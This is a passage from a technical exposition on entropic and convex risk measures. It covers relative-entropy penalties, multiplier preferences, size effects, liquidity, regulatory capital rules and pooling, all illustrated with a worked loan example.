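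Föllmer and Weber compare the alternative models to stress tests that a supervisor takes more or less seriously. For the entropic measure, the minimal penalty is H(Q|P)/γ, and the position with loss (1/γ) log(dQ/dP) attains it. This position is acceptable because its average weight is E[dQ/dP] = 1, and its expected loss under Q is H(Q|P)/γ. If Q is the tilted model for the loan, this position is the loan together with its required capital.

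### Why positive homogeneity fails

If a convex risk measure is positively homogeneous, every positive multiple of an acceptable position is also acceptable. If some acceptable position has a positive expected loss under a model Q, its multiples have arbitrarily large expected losses, so α_min(Q), the highest expected loss under Q over all acceptable positions, is infinite. If no acceptable position has a positive expected loss under Q, then α_min(Q) is 0, the expected loss of the empty position. The minimal penalty of a coherent risk measure is therefore 0 for some models and infinite for all the others.

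Conversely, if the minimal penalty takes only these two values, the dual form becomes

ρ(L) = sup{ E_Q[L] : α_min(Q) = 0 },

and doubling L doubles every term. The equivalence holds only for the minimal penalty. One can add 5 to the penalty of a model halfway between two others without changing ρ, because one of those two always gives at least as high an expected loss.

Expected shortfall at level α corresponds to the set of models that multiply no probability by more than 1/α. At the 5% level, the loan's default probability can be anything up to 20% without penalty, and the worst case of 20% gives the requirement of 20. Models with a higher default probability are excluded.

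Relative entropy, by contrast, can take any value between 0 and infinity. When the loan doubles in size, the expected loss under each model doubles, but the penalty does not change. The old tilted model gives 2 × 2.67 − 0.97 = 4.38 for the doubled loan, which is more than twice 1.70. More pessimistic models can give even higher values, because switching to them adds the same penalty as before but twice as much expected loss.

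Föllmer and Weber question whether an acceptable position should remain acceptable at any size, as it does under a coherent measure. Under the entropic measure, a large enough multiple of a position is unacceptable if the position has a positive expected loss under at least one model with a finite penalty.

### Distrust of the model

The dual form can describe a person who does not fully trust P. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent reached it in 2001 through robust control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers that work even when the model of the machine is slightly wrong. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, describe a decision-maker who has an approximating model and fears the data come from a perturbed version of it. Relative entropy limits the size of the perturbation.

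Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, writes Hansen and Sargent's criterion for a payoff f as

V(f) = min over Q of { E_Q[u(f)] + θH(Q|P) },

where u is a utility function and θ measures trust in P. Economists call these multiplier preferences. An infinite θ gives ordinary expected utility. If u(x) = x, then V is −e_γ(L) with γ = 1/θ, so the risk tolerance 1/γ becomes the degree of trust.

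Relative entropy is a suitable penalty because, as with the biased coin, it reflects how easily data can distinguish two models. If the tilted model of the loan were true, a hundred independent loans would on average add only 0.97 to the log-likelihood ratio in its favour, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 to 1. A lender with records of only a hundred loans would have little reason to rule out a default probability of 2.67%.

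In *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences* (2006), Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini replaced θH(Q|P) with a general penalty c(Q) and found the axioms that characterise the resulting variational preferences. These preferences apply a convex risk measure to utility, as Föllmer and Knispel point out, whereas the older multiple-priors preferences of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler apply a coherent one.

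The two sets of axioms differ over the counterpart of positive homogeneity. Suppose a person with linear utility and θ = 100 must choose between the loan and a sure loss of 1.60. The person takes the sure loss, because the loan is equivalent to losing 1.70. If a fair coin, tossed afterwards, decides whether the chosen loss counts, the expected loss halves in every scenario. The loan is then equivalent to a sure loss of 0.65 and the alternative to one of 0.80, so the person prefers the loan. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of certainty independence rules out this reversal. The weaker axiom of Maccheroni and colleagues allows it, and requires only that, for a given chance of the bet counting, the ranking does not depend on which sure outcome replaces the bet when it does not count.

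### Telling distrust from risk aversion

A person who trusts P completely and has exponential utility with γ = 0.01 would pay 1.70 to get rid of the loan, and so would a person with linear utility who distrusts P with θ = 100. By the variational principle, the two also agree on every other bet under P. If all the bets on offer depend on one source of uncertainty with stated odds P, no number of choices can show whether a person dislikes risk or distrusts the odds.

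Strzalecki shows that a second source of uncertainty can separate the two motives. He uses Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, in which one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer the urn with known proportions.

Suppose a winning bet pays 100. The person with exponential utility gives each colour a probability of one half in both urns and values either bet at 38.0. The person with linear utility values the bet on the known urn at 50, because its odds are known, but values the bet on the unknown urn 12 lower, at 38.0, because of distrust about its odds.

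For people who have both motives, Strzalecki proposes measuring them in turn. The sure amount that a person would accept instead of the bet on the known urn determines the curvature of u, provided u has only one free parameter. Given u, the sure amount for the bet on the unknown urn determines θ. He also proves a version of his results in which neither source has known odds, as long as people may treat the two sources differently.

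How a supervisor interprets γ affects how it should change over time. More data on defaults would be a reason to lower γ if γ represents distrust of P, but not if it represents dislike of large losses.

### Why relative entropy and not another penalty?

Strzalecki's main theorem singles out relative entropy among the penalties that variational preferences allow. It adds one axiom, Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle: if two bets have the same payoffs outside some event, their ranking does not depend on what those common payoffs are. Given at least three separate events that matter to the person, variational preferences satisfy this principle if and only if they are multiplier preferences.

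Expected shortfall violates the principle. Suppose there are three equally likely scenarios and risk is measured by the average of the two worst losses. One position loses 4 in the first scenario and nothing in the second, and another loses 2.5 in both. If both positions lose nothing in the third scenario, their risks are 2 and 2.5, so the first is better. If both lose 10 in the third scenario instead, their risks are 7 and 6.25, so the second is better.

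The proof first uses the sure-thing principle and the other axioms to show that the person maximises E[φ(u(f))] for some increasing function φ. Weak certainty independence then implies that adding the same amount of utility in every scenario never changes a ranking, so φ(x + k) must equal a(k)φ(x) + b(k) for all x and k. Only linear and exponential functions satisfy this equation. The exponential case is the entropic formula applied to utility, so the variational principle turns it into a relative entropy penalty, even though none of the axioms involves entropy.

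Strzalecki's theorem gives axioms that distinguish relative entropy in this setting, which Breuer and Csiszár (2013) overlooked when they wrote in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* that no axioms do. How to interpret the theorem is less clear. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent argue that the axioms of Maccheroni and colleagues and of Strzalecki express doubt about a prior (the weights a person puts on a list of models). Hansen and Sargent were originally concerned instead that every model on the list might be wrong.

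The two kinds of doubt can give very different amounts. Suppose a lender with γ = 0.01 thinks the loan's default probability is either 0.5% or 1.5%, with equal weights. If the lender distrusts only the weights, the expected loss under any alternative lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the penalised worst case is 1.001. If the lender trusts the weights but distrusts both default models, the penalised worst case is 1.70. Hansen and Sargent obtain the second kind of doubt within variational preferences by choosing a different cost function.

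### A class of reference models

A supervisor may have several plausible reference models rather than one. Föllmer and Knispel replace P with a class 𝒫 and take the highest entropic requirement over the class. Exchanging the order of the two suprema gives

sup over P in 𝒫 of e_{P,γ}(L) = sup over Q of { E_Q[L] − (1/γ) H(Q|𝒫) },

where H(Q|𝒫) is the smallest relative entropy of Q with respect to any model in the class. The result is still a convex risk measure, but it need not be law-invariant, because L no longer has a single distribution.

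If the loan's default probability could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, the requirement with γ = 0.01 is 3.38. Models within this range carry no penalty, as under a coherent measure. The penalty rises gradually outside the range. The worst model has a default probability of 5.26%. As γ falls to zero, the requirement approaches 2, the highest expected loss in the range, rather than 1.

Föllmer and Knispel assume that the models in the class agree on which events are impossible and that the class is convex and suitably compact. Each Q with a finite penalty then has a unique nearest reference model. Other authors build the class differently, for example from all models within a given Wasserstein distance of P. This distance measures how far probability must move to turn one model into the other. In economics, *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (2020) combines both doubts similarly.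 Its decision-maker does not know how to weight a set of models and suspects that each is wrong.

### Events that P treats as impossible

Relative entropy is infinite for any model that assigns positive probability to an event with probability zero under P. The worst case therefore excludes every such model, however large γ is. This is a serious objection to a measure meant to guard against errors in P.

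If fraud could turn the loss on the loan into 1,000 but P leaves out this possibility, the requirement is 1.70. If P gives fraud a probability of one in ten thousand, with γ still 0.01, the requirement rises to 117, although the expected loss rises by only 0.1. A supervisor can avoid this omission in this case by giving a small probability to every scenario worth considering, but the requirement then depends heavily on probabilities that are almost impossible to estimate.

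Breuer and Csiszár offer a partial reply to the objection. Relative entropy may exclude some of the models one wants to consider, but the worst expected loss may be almost the same if each of those models is close, in a suitable sense, to a model that relative entropy allows. This argument can work when the loss changes little as outcomes shift slightly. It does not help with the fraud, which P leaves out altogether.

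Another option is to change the penalty. Relative entropy is one of the f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the density dQ/dP. For relative entropy, f(s) grows faster than s, so the penalty is infinite when Q gives positive probability to an event that is impossible under P. For the squared Hellinger distance, f(s) = (√s − 1)², and the penalty is finite. But Breuer and Csiszár find that divergences of this kind are useful only when losses have an upper limit. These divergences also give the same value to every model that has no possible outcomes in common with P, however far its outcomes are from P's.

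The objection is strongest in continuous time, where two models that differ only in volatility can each give probability zero to all the paths the other produces. Föllmer considers Wiener measure, the standard model of a randomly moving continuous path. Under this model, the sum of the path's squared changes over a unit of time, known as realised variance, converges to 1 with certainty as the time grid becomes finer. Every model with finite relative entropy with respect to Wiener measure gives the same limit. If an investor pays 10 for a contract worth 10 times the realised variance, the entropic measure therefore gives the position a risk of zero for every γ, even though the investor loses money if volatility is lower than expected.

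The problem appears even before the limit. With 250 daily changes and γ = 0.01, no level of variance is strictly impossible, but the entropic requirement for the contract is only 0.004. Relative entropy grows with the number of observations, so the penalty on a model with a different volatility quickly becomes too large for that model to affect the requirement.

Föllmer's solution is to divide the relative entropy by the number of time steps before taking the limit. The result, called specific relative entropy, is ½(m − 1 − log m) for a model whose path has variance m instead of 1. With this penalty and γ = 0.01, the contract's requirement is 0.88 and the worst model's variance is 0.83.

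This works only for risks such as volatility. Any model with finite ordinary relative entropy has a specific relative entropy of zero, so the new measure applies no penalty to it. For example, if a position loses 100 when the path ends below a level, and there is a 1% chance of this, its requirement is the full 100.

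## What happens to the requirement when a position grows or shrinks?

Doubling a position more than doubles its entropic requirement, because the relative entropy penalties do not double with it. The log-moment formula gives the exact amount. For any factor λ above 0,

e_γ(λL) = (1/γ) log E[exp(γλL)] = λ · (1/(λγ)) log E[exp(λγL)] = λ e_{λγ}(L).

The middle step only multiplies and divides by λ. The resulting scaling identity means that multiplying a position by λ has the same effect on the requirement per unit as multiplying risk aversion by λ. A supervisor with γ = 0.01 sets the same requirement per loan for ten loans to one borrower as a supervisor with γ = 0.1 sets for a single loan.

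Barrieu and El Karoui use the same idea to turn any convex risk measure ρ into a family ρ_t(L) = tρ(L/t), where t is the risk tolerance. The entropic measure with γ = 1 becomes the entropic measure with γ = 1/t. If ρ is coherent, every member of the family equals ρ, so risk tolerance has no effect.

### From the expected loss to the largest loss

The table shows the requirement for different numbers of loans to the same borrower. Each loan loses 100 if the borrower defaults, which happens with probability 1%. Risk aversion is 0.01 throughout.

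| Number of loans λ | Requirement | Requirement per loan | Default probability under the tilted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 1.05 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 6.19 | 3.10 | 6.9% |
| 5 | 90.6 | 18.1 | 60.0% |
| 10 | 539.9 | 54.0 | 99.6% |
| 100 | 9,539 | 95.4 | Almost 100% |

Going from two loans to ten multiplies the position by 5 and the requirement by 87, because the odds of default under the tilted model rise with the size of the position. For λ loans, the tilting multiplies those odds by exp(γ × 100λ), which here is exp(λ), so each further loan multiplies them by 2.72. The odds start at 1 to 99 for a very small position and reach 1 to 1 at about 4.6 loans. At ten loans, default is nearly certain under the tilted model.

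The same model gives the cost of a small addition to the position. Differentiating the requirement with respect to λ gives

E[L exp(γλL)] / E[exp(γλL)],

which is the expected loss per loan under the tilted model. At one loan, the requirement is rising at a rate of 2.67 per loan. At ten, it is rising at 99.6, almost the full amount at risk.

The requirement per unit, e_{λγ}(L), rises with λ because the entropic measure rises with risk aversion. It approaches the expected loss as λ falls to 0 and the largest possible loss as λ grows, just as e_γ(L) does for small and large γ. For a large number of loans, the total requirement is very close to 100λ − 460.5, which is the whole amount at risk less a discount of (1/γ) log(1/0.01) that does not grow with the position.

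Barrieu and El Karoui show that other convex risk measures also have two such limits, provided ρ(0) = 0, and that both limits are coherent. For small positions, the requirement per unit approaches the worst expected loss over the models with zero penalty. For large positions, it approaches the worst expected loss over all models with a finite penalty. In the entropic case, only P has zero penalty, so the small-position limit is the expected loss under P. The models with a finite penalty include ones that put all their weight on outcomes close to the worst, so the large-position limit is the largest loss.

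If losses have no upper limit, the requirement per unit grows without limit as the position grows. For a normal loss it is μ + (γ/2)λσ², which rises linearly with the position's scale λ. For an exponentially distributed loss it becomes infinite at a finite λ. With a mean of 60 and γ = 0.01, this happens at λ = 1/(0.01 × 60), or about 1.67.

### Why two positions can need more together than apart

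Subadditivity fails when the loan is added to itself. The requirement for two loans to the same borrower is 6.19, while the separate requirements add up to 3.41. Subadditivity fails in the same way for any loss L that is not certain, because e_γ(L + L) = 2e_{2γ}(L), which exceeds 2e_γ(L). The requirement for two loans to independent borrowers is only 3.41, so the extra 2.78 is a charge for concentration. A firm could try to avoid the charge by placing the loans in separate subsidiaries.

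In *Star-shaped Risk Measures*, Castagnoli, Cattelan and colleagues (2021) study all monetary risk measures whose requirement per unit never falls as a position grows. They call these measures star-shaped. Equivalently, scaling down an acceptable position never makes it unacceptable. Every normalised convex risk measure is star-shaped, and so is value at risk, whose requirement per unit is constant.

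A subadditive measure is star-shaped only if it is positively homogeneous, which extends the earlier result for convex measures. A supervisor who wants large positions to require more capital per unit therefore has to give up subadditivity. Star-shapedness is enough for this purpose, and the supervisor does not have to adopt convexity, which also restricts how the risks of different positions combine.

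### The units of risk aversion

The scaling identity shows how γ, which is measured in units of one over money, must change with the currency. If an accountant converts losses into a currency with c units to the old one, then

e_{γ/c}(cL) = c e_γ(L).

Dividing γ by c therefore leaves the requirement unchanged in real terms. At 160 yen to the euro, the loan of 100 euros is 16,000 yen, and a γ of 0.01 per euro is 0.0000625 per yen. The requirement is 272.6 yen, or 1.70 euros. If the accountant mistakenly uses a γ of 0.01 per yen, the requirement is 15,539 yen, or 97 euros.

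Conversion is harder when exchange rates move. If one supervisor fixes γ in euros and another fixes it in yen, their requirements agree at only one exchange rate. Inflation causes a similar problem. If all prices double and γ stays the same, the requirement for a loan of the same real value rises from 1.70 to 6.19, which is worth 3.10 in the old money. The supervisor would have to halve γ to prevent this real increase. Discounting raises the same issue because money next year is a different unit from money today.

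Independence of currency, often given as a reason for positive homogeneity, implies it only for a rule that uses no amount of money other than the losses themselves. Without positive homogeneity, the result of such a rule would depend on the choice of unit. The entropic measure also uses the risk tolerance 1/γ, which is an amount of money. By the conversion rule, if both the losses and the risk tolerance double, the requirement doubles exactly. The real objection to the entropic measure is that somebody has to choose the risk tolerance and keep it up to date, whereas expected shortfall needs only a probability level.

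### Should an acceptable position stay acceptable at any size?

Suppose the lender receives a fee of 2 for each loan, so the expected profit per loan is 1. One loan is acceptable under the entropic measure because its requirement before fees, 1.70, is less than 2. Two loans to the same borrower have a requirement before fees of 6.19, so the lender needs 2.19 of capital after receiving fees of 4. The position is acceptable up to about 1.28 loans, where the requirement per loan before fees equals the fee.

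A coherent measure sets no such limit. Expected shortfall at the 5% level is 20 per loan, so the loan is unacceptable at every size with a fee of 2 and acceptable at every size with a fee of 21. At the higher fee, a lender could make a million loans to one borrower without holding any capital, although a default would cost 79 million after fees. The entropic measure sets a limit of about 5.3 loans at a fee of 21. Föllmer and Weber object to coherence for this reason.

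The objection is strong if capital rules are the only check on concentration. It is weaker if a supervisor also limits exposure to each borrower, because the coherent measure then applies only to positions within the limit.

Subadditivity already implies that doubling a position at most doubles its risk. Artzner and colleagues added the opposite inequality, and so required equality, to describe what a government or an exchange might impose when there is no netting or diversification, especially since a government does not stop many firms from taking the same position. If ten firms each hold one of the loans, the total loss on default is 1,000, just as if one firm held all ten. Under expected shortfall, the total requirement is 200 in both cases. Under the entropic measure, it is 17.0 for the ten firms and 539.9 for the single firm. Someone concerned with the total loss to the economy has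 reason to prefer expected shortfall, while someone concerned with the survival of each firm may prefer the entropic measure.

### Limited hedges

Trading limits can also turn a coherent requirement into one that is only convex, and in this case they cause the size effect. For example, a supervisor might require enough capital to cover the largest possible loss, which is a coherent rule. The lender can fully insure one loan to a borrower for 2, but cannot buy insurance on a second loan to the same borrower.

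With one loan, the lender buys the insurance and needs capital of 2. With two loans, one is uninsured, so the requirement is 102. With ten loans, it is 902. The requirement per loan rises from 2 to 51 and then to 90.2, although the supervisor's underlying rule is positively homogeneous. If insurance were unlimited, the requirement would be 2 per loan at every size.

*Risk measures beyond frictionless markets* (Arduca and Munari, 2021) combines trading limits with transaction costs, and its requirements lose cash additivity too. If a firm has to pay to put its capital into the required assets, exactly 10 more in capital cannot cover an extra sure loss of 10.

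In the insurance example, the requirement starts to rise steeply once the position exceeds the amount of insurance on offer, which a supervisor can observe and update. The entropic measure also rises steeply after a certain size, about 4.6 loans with γ = 0.01, but that size depends on γ and the default probability, not on the market for hedges.

### Does γ measure liquidity?

Föllmer and Schied wanted risk measures to allow for the difficulty of selling very large positions. The entropic measure may seem to do this, because it grows faster than the position.

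If the loss per unit is normal with variance σ², the requirement for λ units exceeds the expected loss by (γ/2)σ²λ², where γ is risk aversion. The cost of selling a large position can have the same form. If selling λ units lowers the average price by kλ, the sale costs kλ². But the entropic coefficient, γσ²/2, depends only on volatility and risk aversion, not on how much of the asset the market can absorb.

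Suppose two assets have normal losses with mean 0 and standard deviation 5 per unit, and an investor holds 100 units of one of them. With γ = 0.01, the entropic requirement is 0.005 × 25 × 10,000 = 1,250 for either asset. If selling 100 units lowers the average price by 1 in the first market and by 20 in the second, the selling costs are 100 and 2,000. Expected shortfall at the 2.5% level is 1,169 for either asset, and adding the selling costs raises it to 1,269 for the first and 3,169 for the second. So a coherent measure distinguishes the two assets when the loss includes the cost of selling, even though the entropic measure without that cost does not.

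Acerbi and Scandolo (2008), in *Liquidity risk theory and coherent measures of risk*, build their theory on this distinction between a portfolio and its value. In an illiquid market, a portfolio's value is not linear in its contents, because the price per unit depends on the amount for sale. If the value of a mix of two portfolios is at least the mix of their values, then the loss on the mix is at most the mix of their losses. Applying a coherent measure to these losses gives a requirement that is convex in the portfolio, so convexity follows from illiquidity and does not have to be an axiom.

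Artzner and colleagues had made a similar point in 1999. They wrote that if large positions take longer to sell, the calculation of future net worth should include the effects, and that subadditivity and positive homogeneity then remain reasonable. They required risk to grow at least in proportion to size because of the absence of netting, and treated liquidity as a separate matter. Castagnoli and colleagues, however, present liquidity as their reason for that requirement.

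*Liquidity, risk measures, and concentration of measure* (Lacker, 2015) gives the fullest defence of using convex measures directly. Lacker calls the curve of ρ(λL) against λ a liquidity risk profile, and deliberately leaves open whether illiquidity comes from search costs, transaction costs or a lack of counterparties. He argues that coherence returns when liquidity risk vanishes, because ρ(λL)/λ approaches a coherent measure as λ falls to 0. Acerbi and Scandolo had objected that it does not return, because convex measures break homogeneity for all portfolios, regardless of size or content.

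Lacker illustrates this with the gap between buying and selling prices. An insurer using the entropic measure with γ = 0.01 would charge at least 1.70 to insure the loan and pay at most 0.63 to receive the same insurance, a gap of 1.07. For a tenth of the loan, the prices are 1.05 and 0.95 per whole loan, a gap of 0.10. Expected shortfall at the 5% level gives prices of 20 and 0 per whole loan, a gap of 20 however small the contract. So the entropic measure resembles a liquid market for small trades, while expected shortfall does not.

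This answers the objection only for small positions. Acerbi and Scandolo were concerned with liquid markets, where even a large position may be easy to sell. For a large position in such a market, the entropic requirement still grows faster than the position.

Lacker also replies that the profile depends heavily on the loss and on what the firm already holds. The result that small positions need only their expected loss assumes that the firm holds nothing else. A lender with no other loans needs 0.105 for a tenth of a loan, while a lender that already has ten loans to the same borrower needs a further 9.96 for the same tenth. The existing portfolio therefore matters, but only through the joint distribution of the losses.

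For a bounded loss, the whole profile contains exactly the same information as the probability distribution. The profile gives the moment generating function, which determines the distribution, and the distribution in turn gives the profile. Lacker's mathematical results concern this link. For example, suppose the entropic requirement for a loss with mean zero never exceeds γσ²λ²/2 at any size. The earlier bound on large losses, applied to λL, gives

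P(L ≥ t) ≤ exp(γ²σ²λ²/2 − γλt).

Choosing λ = t/(γσ²) minimizes the right side, and the bound becomes exp(−t²/(2σ²)). The growth of the requirement with size therefore limits how heavy the tail of losses can be. This growth adds no information about trading volume beyond what is already in the distribution of L. The journal version, *Liquidity, Risk Measures, and Concentration of Measure*, calls the curves simply "risk profiles" and presents liquidity as an interpretation suggested by the original axioms.

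A fixed γ thus measures aversion to large losses, not market depth. One could use a higher γ for assets that are harder to sell, but a portfolio of several assets needs a single γ for the measure to account for how their losses move together.

Liquidity risk models explicitly add the liquidity information that the entropic measure lacks. Weber, Anderson and colleagues (2013), in *Liquidity-Adjusted Risk Measures*, include the effect of trades on prices and limited access to financing, and obtain a cash-additive measure that still works as a capital requirement. Cont and Wagalath, in *Risk management for whales*, add liquidation costs to value at risk and find in real-life examples that these costs have a substantial effect on portfolios with large concentrated positions. Either approach can be combined with the entropic measure, so that γ represents aversion to large losses and the loss includes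 the cost of selling.

### What regulators use

The main international capital rules use positively homogeneous measures. For banks that use their own models of market risk, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* requires expected shortfall at the 2.5% level, calibrated to a period of stress. For insurers, Solvency II uses value at risk at a 99.5% confidence level over one year, according to EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*. The Swiss Solvency Test uses expected shortfall at the 1% level, also over one year.

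If we ignore the other details of each regime, the requirement for the loan is 40 under Basel's measure and 100 under each of the other two. For ten loans to the same borrower, the requirements are 400 and 1,000, so the requirement per loan is no higher for the larger position under any of the three measures.

Basel's rules adjust for liquidity. Banks first calculate expected shortfall over 10 days and then scale it up for risks that take longer to sell or hedge. The period is 10 days for the share prices of large companies, 20 for those of small companies and 120 for the volatility of credit spreads. For a portfolio exposed only to 120-day risks, the scaled expected shortfall is √12, or about 3.46, times the 10-day figure.

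These periods depend on the type of risk, not the size of the position. A bank holding half of a small company's shares gets the same 20 days as a bank holding a hundred shares. With its supervisor's approval, a bank can lengthen the period for a particular trading desk to allow for a very large position. But the formula does not do this automatically, and doubling every position doubles the result.

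The standard formula in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009) also scales in proportion. For each pair of risk categories, it multiplies the two requirements together and by their correlation. It then adds up the products and takes the square root, so doubling the requirement for every category doubles the total. Article 122 allows insurers to use a different risk measure in their internal models, provided that policyholders receive equivalent protection. An insurer could use the entropic measure internally, but would still have to show that its capital met the 99.5% standard.

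A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and collects a deposit, called margin, from each. If a member defaults, the clearing house has to close out that member's trades, so it is more directly exposed to the cost of selling large positions. Castagnoli and colleagues cite Glasserman, Moallemi and Yuan, who conclude that margin must grow faster than the position to cover this cost. Members can respond by splitting a trade among several clearing houses.

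Bank and insurance regulators mostly handle concentration through separate rules. Basel's large exposures standard generally limits a bank's exposure to a single counterparty or group of connected counterparties to 25% of its Tier 1 capital, the part of its capital best able to absorb losses. Solvency II's standard formula adds a charge for the part of an exposure that exceeds a set share of the insurer's assets. Both rules compare an exposure with the firm's own capital or assets, whereas with a fixed γ its absolute size in money is what matters.

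A supervisor could bring the entropic measure closer to this practice by setting the risk tolerance 1/γ at a fixed share of a firm's capital. If the share is 1%, a firm with capital of 10,000 has a γ of 0.01 and needs 1.70 for one loan. A firm ten times as large, with ten loans to the same borrower, has a γ of 0.001 and needs 17.0, the same fraction of its capital. The drawback is that the requirement for a given position depends on who holds it. The larger firm would need only 1.05 for a single loan.

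## Do pooling, splitting and sharing reduce the requirement?

Lenders and insurers grow mostly by adding customers rather than enlarging a single contract. Under the entropic measure, these two kinds of growth require very different amounts of capital. With γ = 0.01, ten independent loans that each lose 100 with probability 1% need capital of 17.0, while one loan ten times as large needs 539.9. But 17.0 is ten times what each of the smaller loans needs on its own, so pooling independent loans on one balance sheet does not reduce the capital required. Dividing a loss among several balance sheets reduces the total requirement, whether one owner splits a firm into subsidiaries or separate firms agree to share their losses.

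### Pooling independent contracts

The entropic measure is additive over independent losses, so the capital per contract is the same however many identical contracts are pooled. An insurer would expect it to fall as the pool grows. Ten thousand of the loans have an expected total loss of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 995, but the entropic requirement is 17,037, about seven standard deviations above the expected loss.

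Föllmer and Knispel (2011), in *Convex Capital Requirements for Large Portfolios*, studied how the capital per contract behaves under other risk measures as n grows. Under expected shortfall at level α, it approaches the expected loss, and the excess falls like one over the square root of n:

√n × (capital per contract − E[L]) → σφ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α,

where σ is the standard deviation of one contract, and φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Their proof relies on positive homogeneity. It lets them subtract the mean of the total loss and divide by its standard deviation without changing the problem, and the central limit theorem does the rest.

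They had found the same rate for the coherent entropic measure, which is the worst expected loss over models with relative entropy of at most c. The constant there is σ√(2c). The table compares the capital per loan under the three measures, with expected shortfall at the 5% level and c = log 20, or about 3. Expected shortfall at this level is the worst expected loss over models that multiply no probability by more than 20. These models have relative entropy of at most log 20, so expected shortfall never exceeds the coherent entropic measure.

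| Independent loans | Entropic, γ = 0.01 | Expected shortfall, 5% | Coherent entropic, c = log 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 20.00 | 76.8 |
| 10 | 1.70 | 10.88 | 15.8 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 3.45 | 4.28 |
| 1,000 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.86 |
| 10,000 | 1.70 | 1.21 | 1.25 |

For small portfolios, the entropic requirement is by far the lowest of the three. Expected shortfall matches it at about a thousand loans and is lower for larger portfolios.

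The difference follows from the dual form. Relative entropy adds up over independent loans, so a model that raises every default probability from 1% to 2.67% has a relative entropy of 0.0097 per loan, or 97 for ten thousand loans. The coherent entropic measure limits relative entropy to a fixed c for the whole portfolio, or c/n per loan. Tilting a loan's distribution by a small amount θ raises its expected loss by about θσ² and has a relative entropy of about θ²σ²/2. A relative entropy of c/n therefore allows a loan's expected loss to rise by about σ√(2c/n), which is Föllmer and Knispel's result. The ordinary entropic measure penalises relative entropy instead of limiting it. Both the portfolio's rise in expected loss and the penalty are proportional to n, so the worst-case default probability stays at 2.67% however many loans there are.

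Föllmer and Knispel also have a theorem for all law-invariant convex measures. Any such measure is a worst case over mixtures of expected shortfalls at different levels α, less a penalty for each mixture. The capital per contract approaches the expected loss if the penalties are bounded and the average of log(1/α) has a common bound across the mixtures with finite penalty, which limits the weight they put on extreme levels. The entropic measure fails the second condition because expected shortfall has a finite penalty at every level, however extreme.

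Truncating the entropic measure by leaving out all models with relative entropy above c restores the usual behaviour. The total penalty is then at most c/γ, which is negligible per contract in a large portfolio. With c = log 20, the requirement for a thousand loans falls from 1.70 to 1.56 per loan.

Pooling cannot remove an error that affects every contract. For coherent measures with a class of reference models, Föllmer and Knispel show that the capital per contract approaches the highest expected loss in the class as the pool grows. If the default probability could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, the limit is 2 per loan.

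Positive dependence between losses makes pooling even less attractive under the entropic measure. Two losses are positively dependent here if both are large together at least as often as they would be if they were independent. Tsanakas (2007), in *To split or not to split*, points out that such losses need at least as much capital together as apart. Suppose two of the loans default together with probability 0.2%, instead of 0.01% under independence. They then need capital of 3.95 together and 3.41 apart. Even two loans that never default together need 3.38, a saving of only 0.03. By contrast, expected shortfall at the 1% level is 120 for the two positively dependent loans together and 200 apart.

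Tsanakas calls this property of the entropic measure "a rather harsh requirement". His alternative averages the exponential weights under probabilities distorted to emphasize bad outcomes. One version averages them over the worst 1% of cases, so the requirement is (1/γ) log ES(exp(γL)), where ES is expected shortfall at the 1% level. With γ = 0.01, the two positively dependent loans then need 129.5 together and 200 apart. The measure still depends on position size, but much less strongly.

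### The reply from ruin theory

There is a reason to charge the same amount for every contract, however many there are. It comes from Lundberg's inequality, the bound on the probability of ruin mentioned earlier, which is named after the actuary Filip Lundberg. Suppose an insurer starts with capital u. In each period it collects a premium p = e_γ(L) and pays an independent claim with the same distribution as L. After t periods, its surplus is

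U_t = u + tp − (L₁ + … + L_t).

Let M_t = exp(−γU_t), which is large when the surplus is low. Given everything that has happened up to period t, the expected value of M in the next period is

M_t exp(−γp) E[exp(γL)] = M_t,

because E[exp(γL)] = exp(γp) by the definition of the premium. The expected value of M therefore stays at its starting value, exp(−γu). It also stays there if the calculation stops at the first period in which the surplus is negative, or at period t if that comes first. In the case of ruin, M is above 1 at the stopping time, and otherwise it is still positive. The probability of ruin by period t is therefore at most exp(−γu). The bound does not depend on t, so it also holds for ruin at any time in the future.

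For a lender that makes one loan at a time, the bound is close to the true probability. The surplus can fall no lower than −98.30 in the period of ruin, so M is at most 2.67. With γ = 0.01 and initial capital of 461, the probability of ruin is between 0.37% and 1%.

If the lender charged only the expected loss of 1, it would eventually be ruined with certainty, whatever its initial capital. A business that never stops needs some margin on every contract, and that margin shrinks with more initial capital but not with the number of past contracts. A lender that tolerates a ruin probability of 1% can set γ = log(100)/u. Raising u from 461 to 4,605 lowers γ from 0.01 to 0.001 and the premium from 1.70 to 1.05.

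The argument is much weaker for a large portfolio that the lender settles all at once. Suppose the lender makes ten thousand loans at the premium of 1.70, starts with 461, and closes after one period. It expects 100 defaults and is ruined only if there are at least 175. The bound on the probability of ruin is still 1%, but the actual probability is below one in a billion. The entropic measure therefore makes more sense as a premium for a continuing business than as a one-period capital requirement for many independent contracts.

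### Splitting one loss among subsidiaries

If a firm divides a loss L equally among n subsidiaries, each needs e_γ(L/n). By the scaling identity, the total is

n·e_γ(L/n) = e_{γ/n}(L),

which falls towards the expected loss as n grows. For the single loan, ten subsidiaries reduce the total from 1.70 to 1.05. The saving is far greater for a large position. Ten loans to the same borrower need 539.9 in one firm, 181.2 in two, 31.0 in five, 17.0 in ten and 10.5 in a hundred.

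Dividing a loss L equally among n identical subsidiaries minimizes their total requirement. If L₁, …, L_n add up to L, convexity implies that the average of their requirements is at least e_γ(L/n), so the total is at least n·e_γ(L/n). The same proof works for every convex risk measure.

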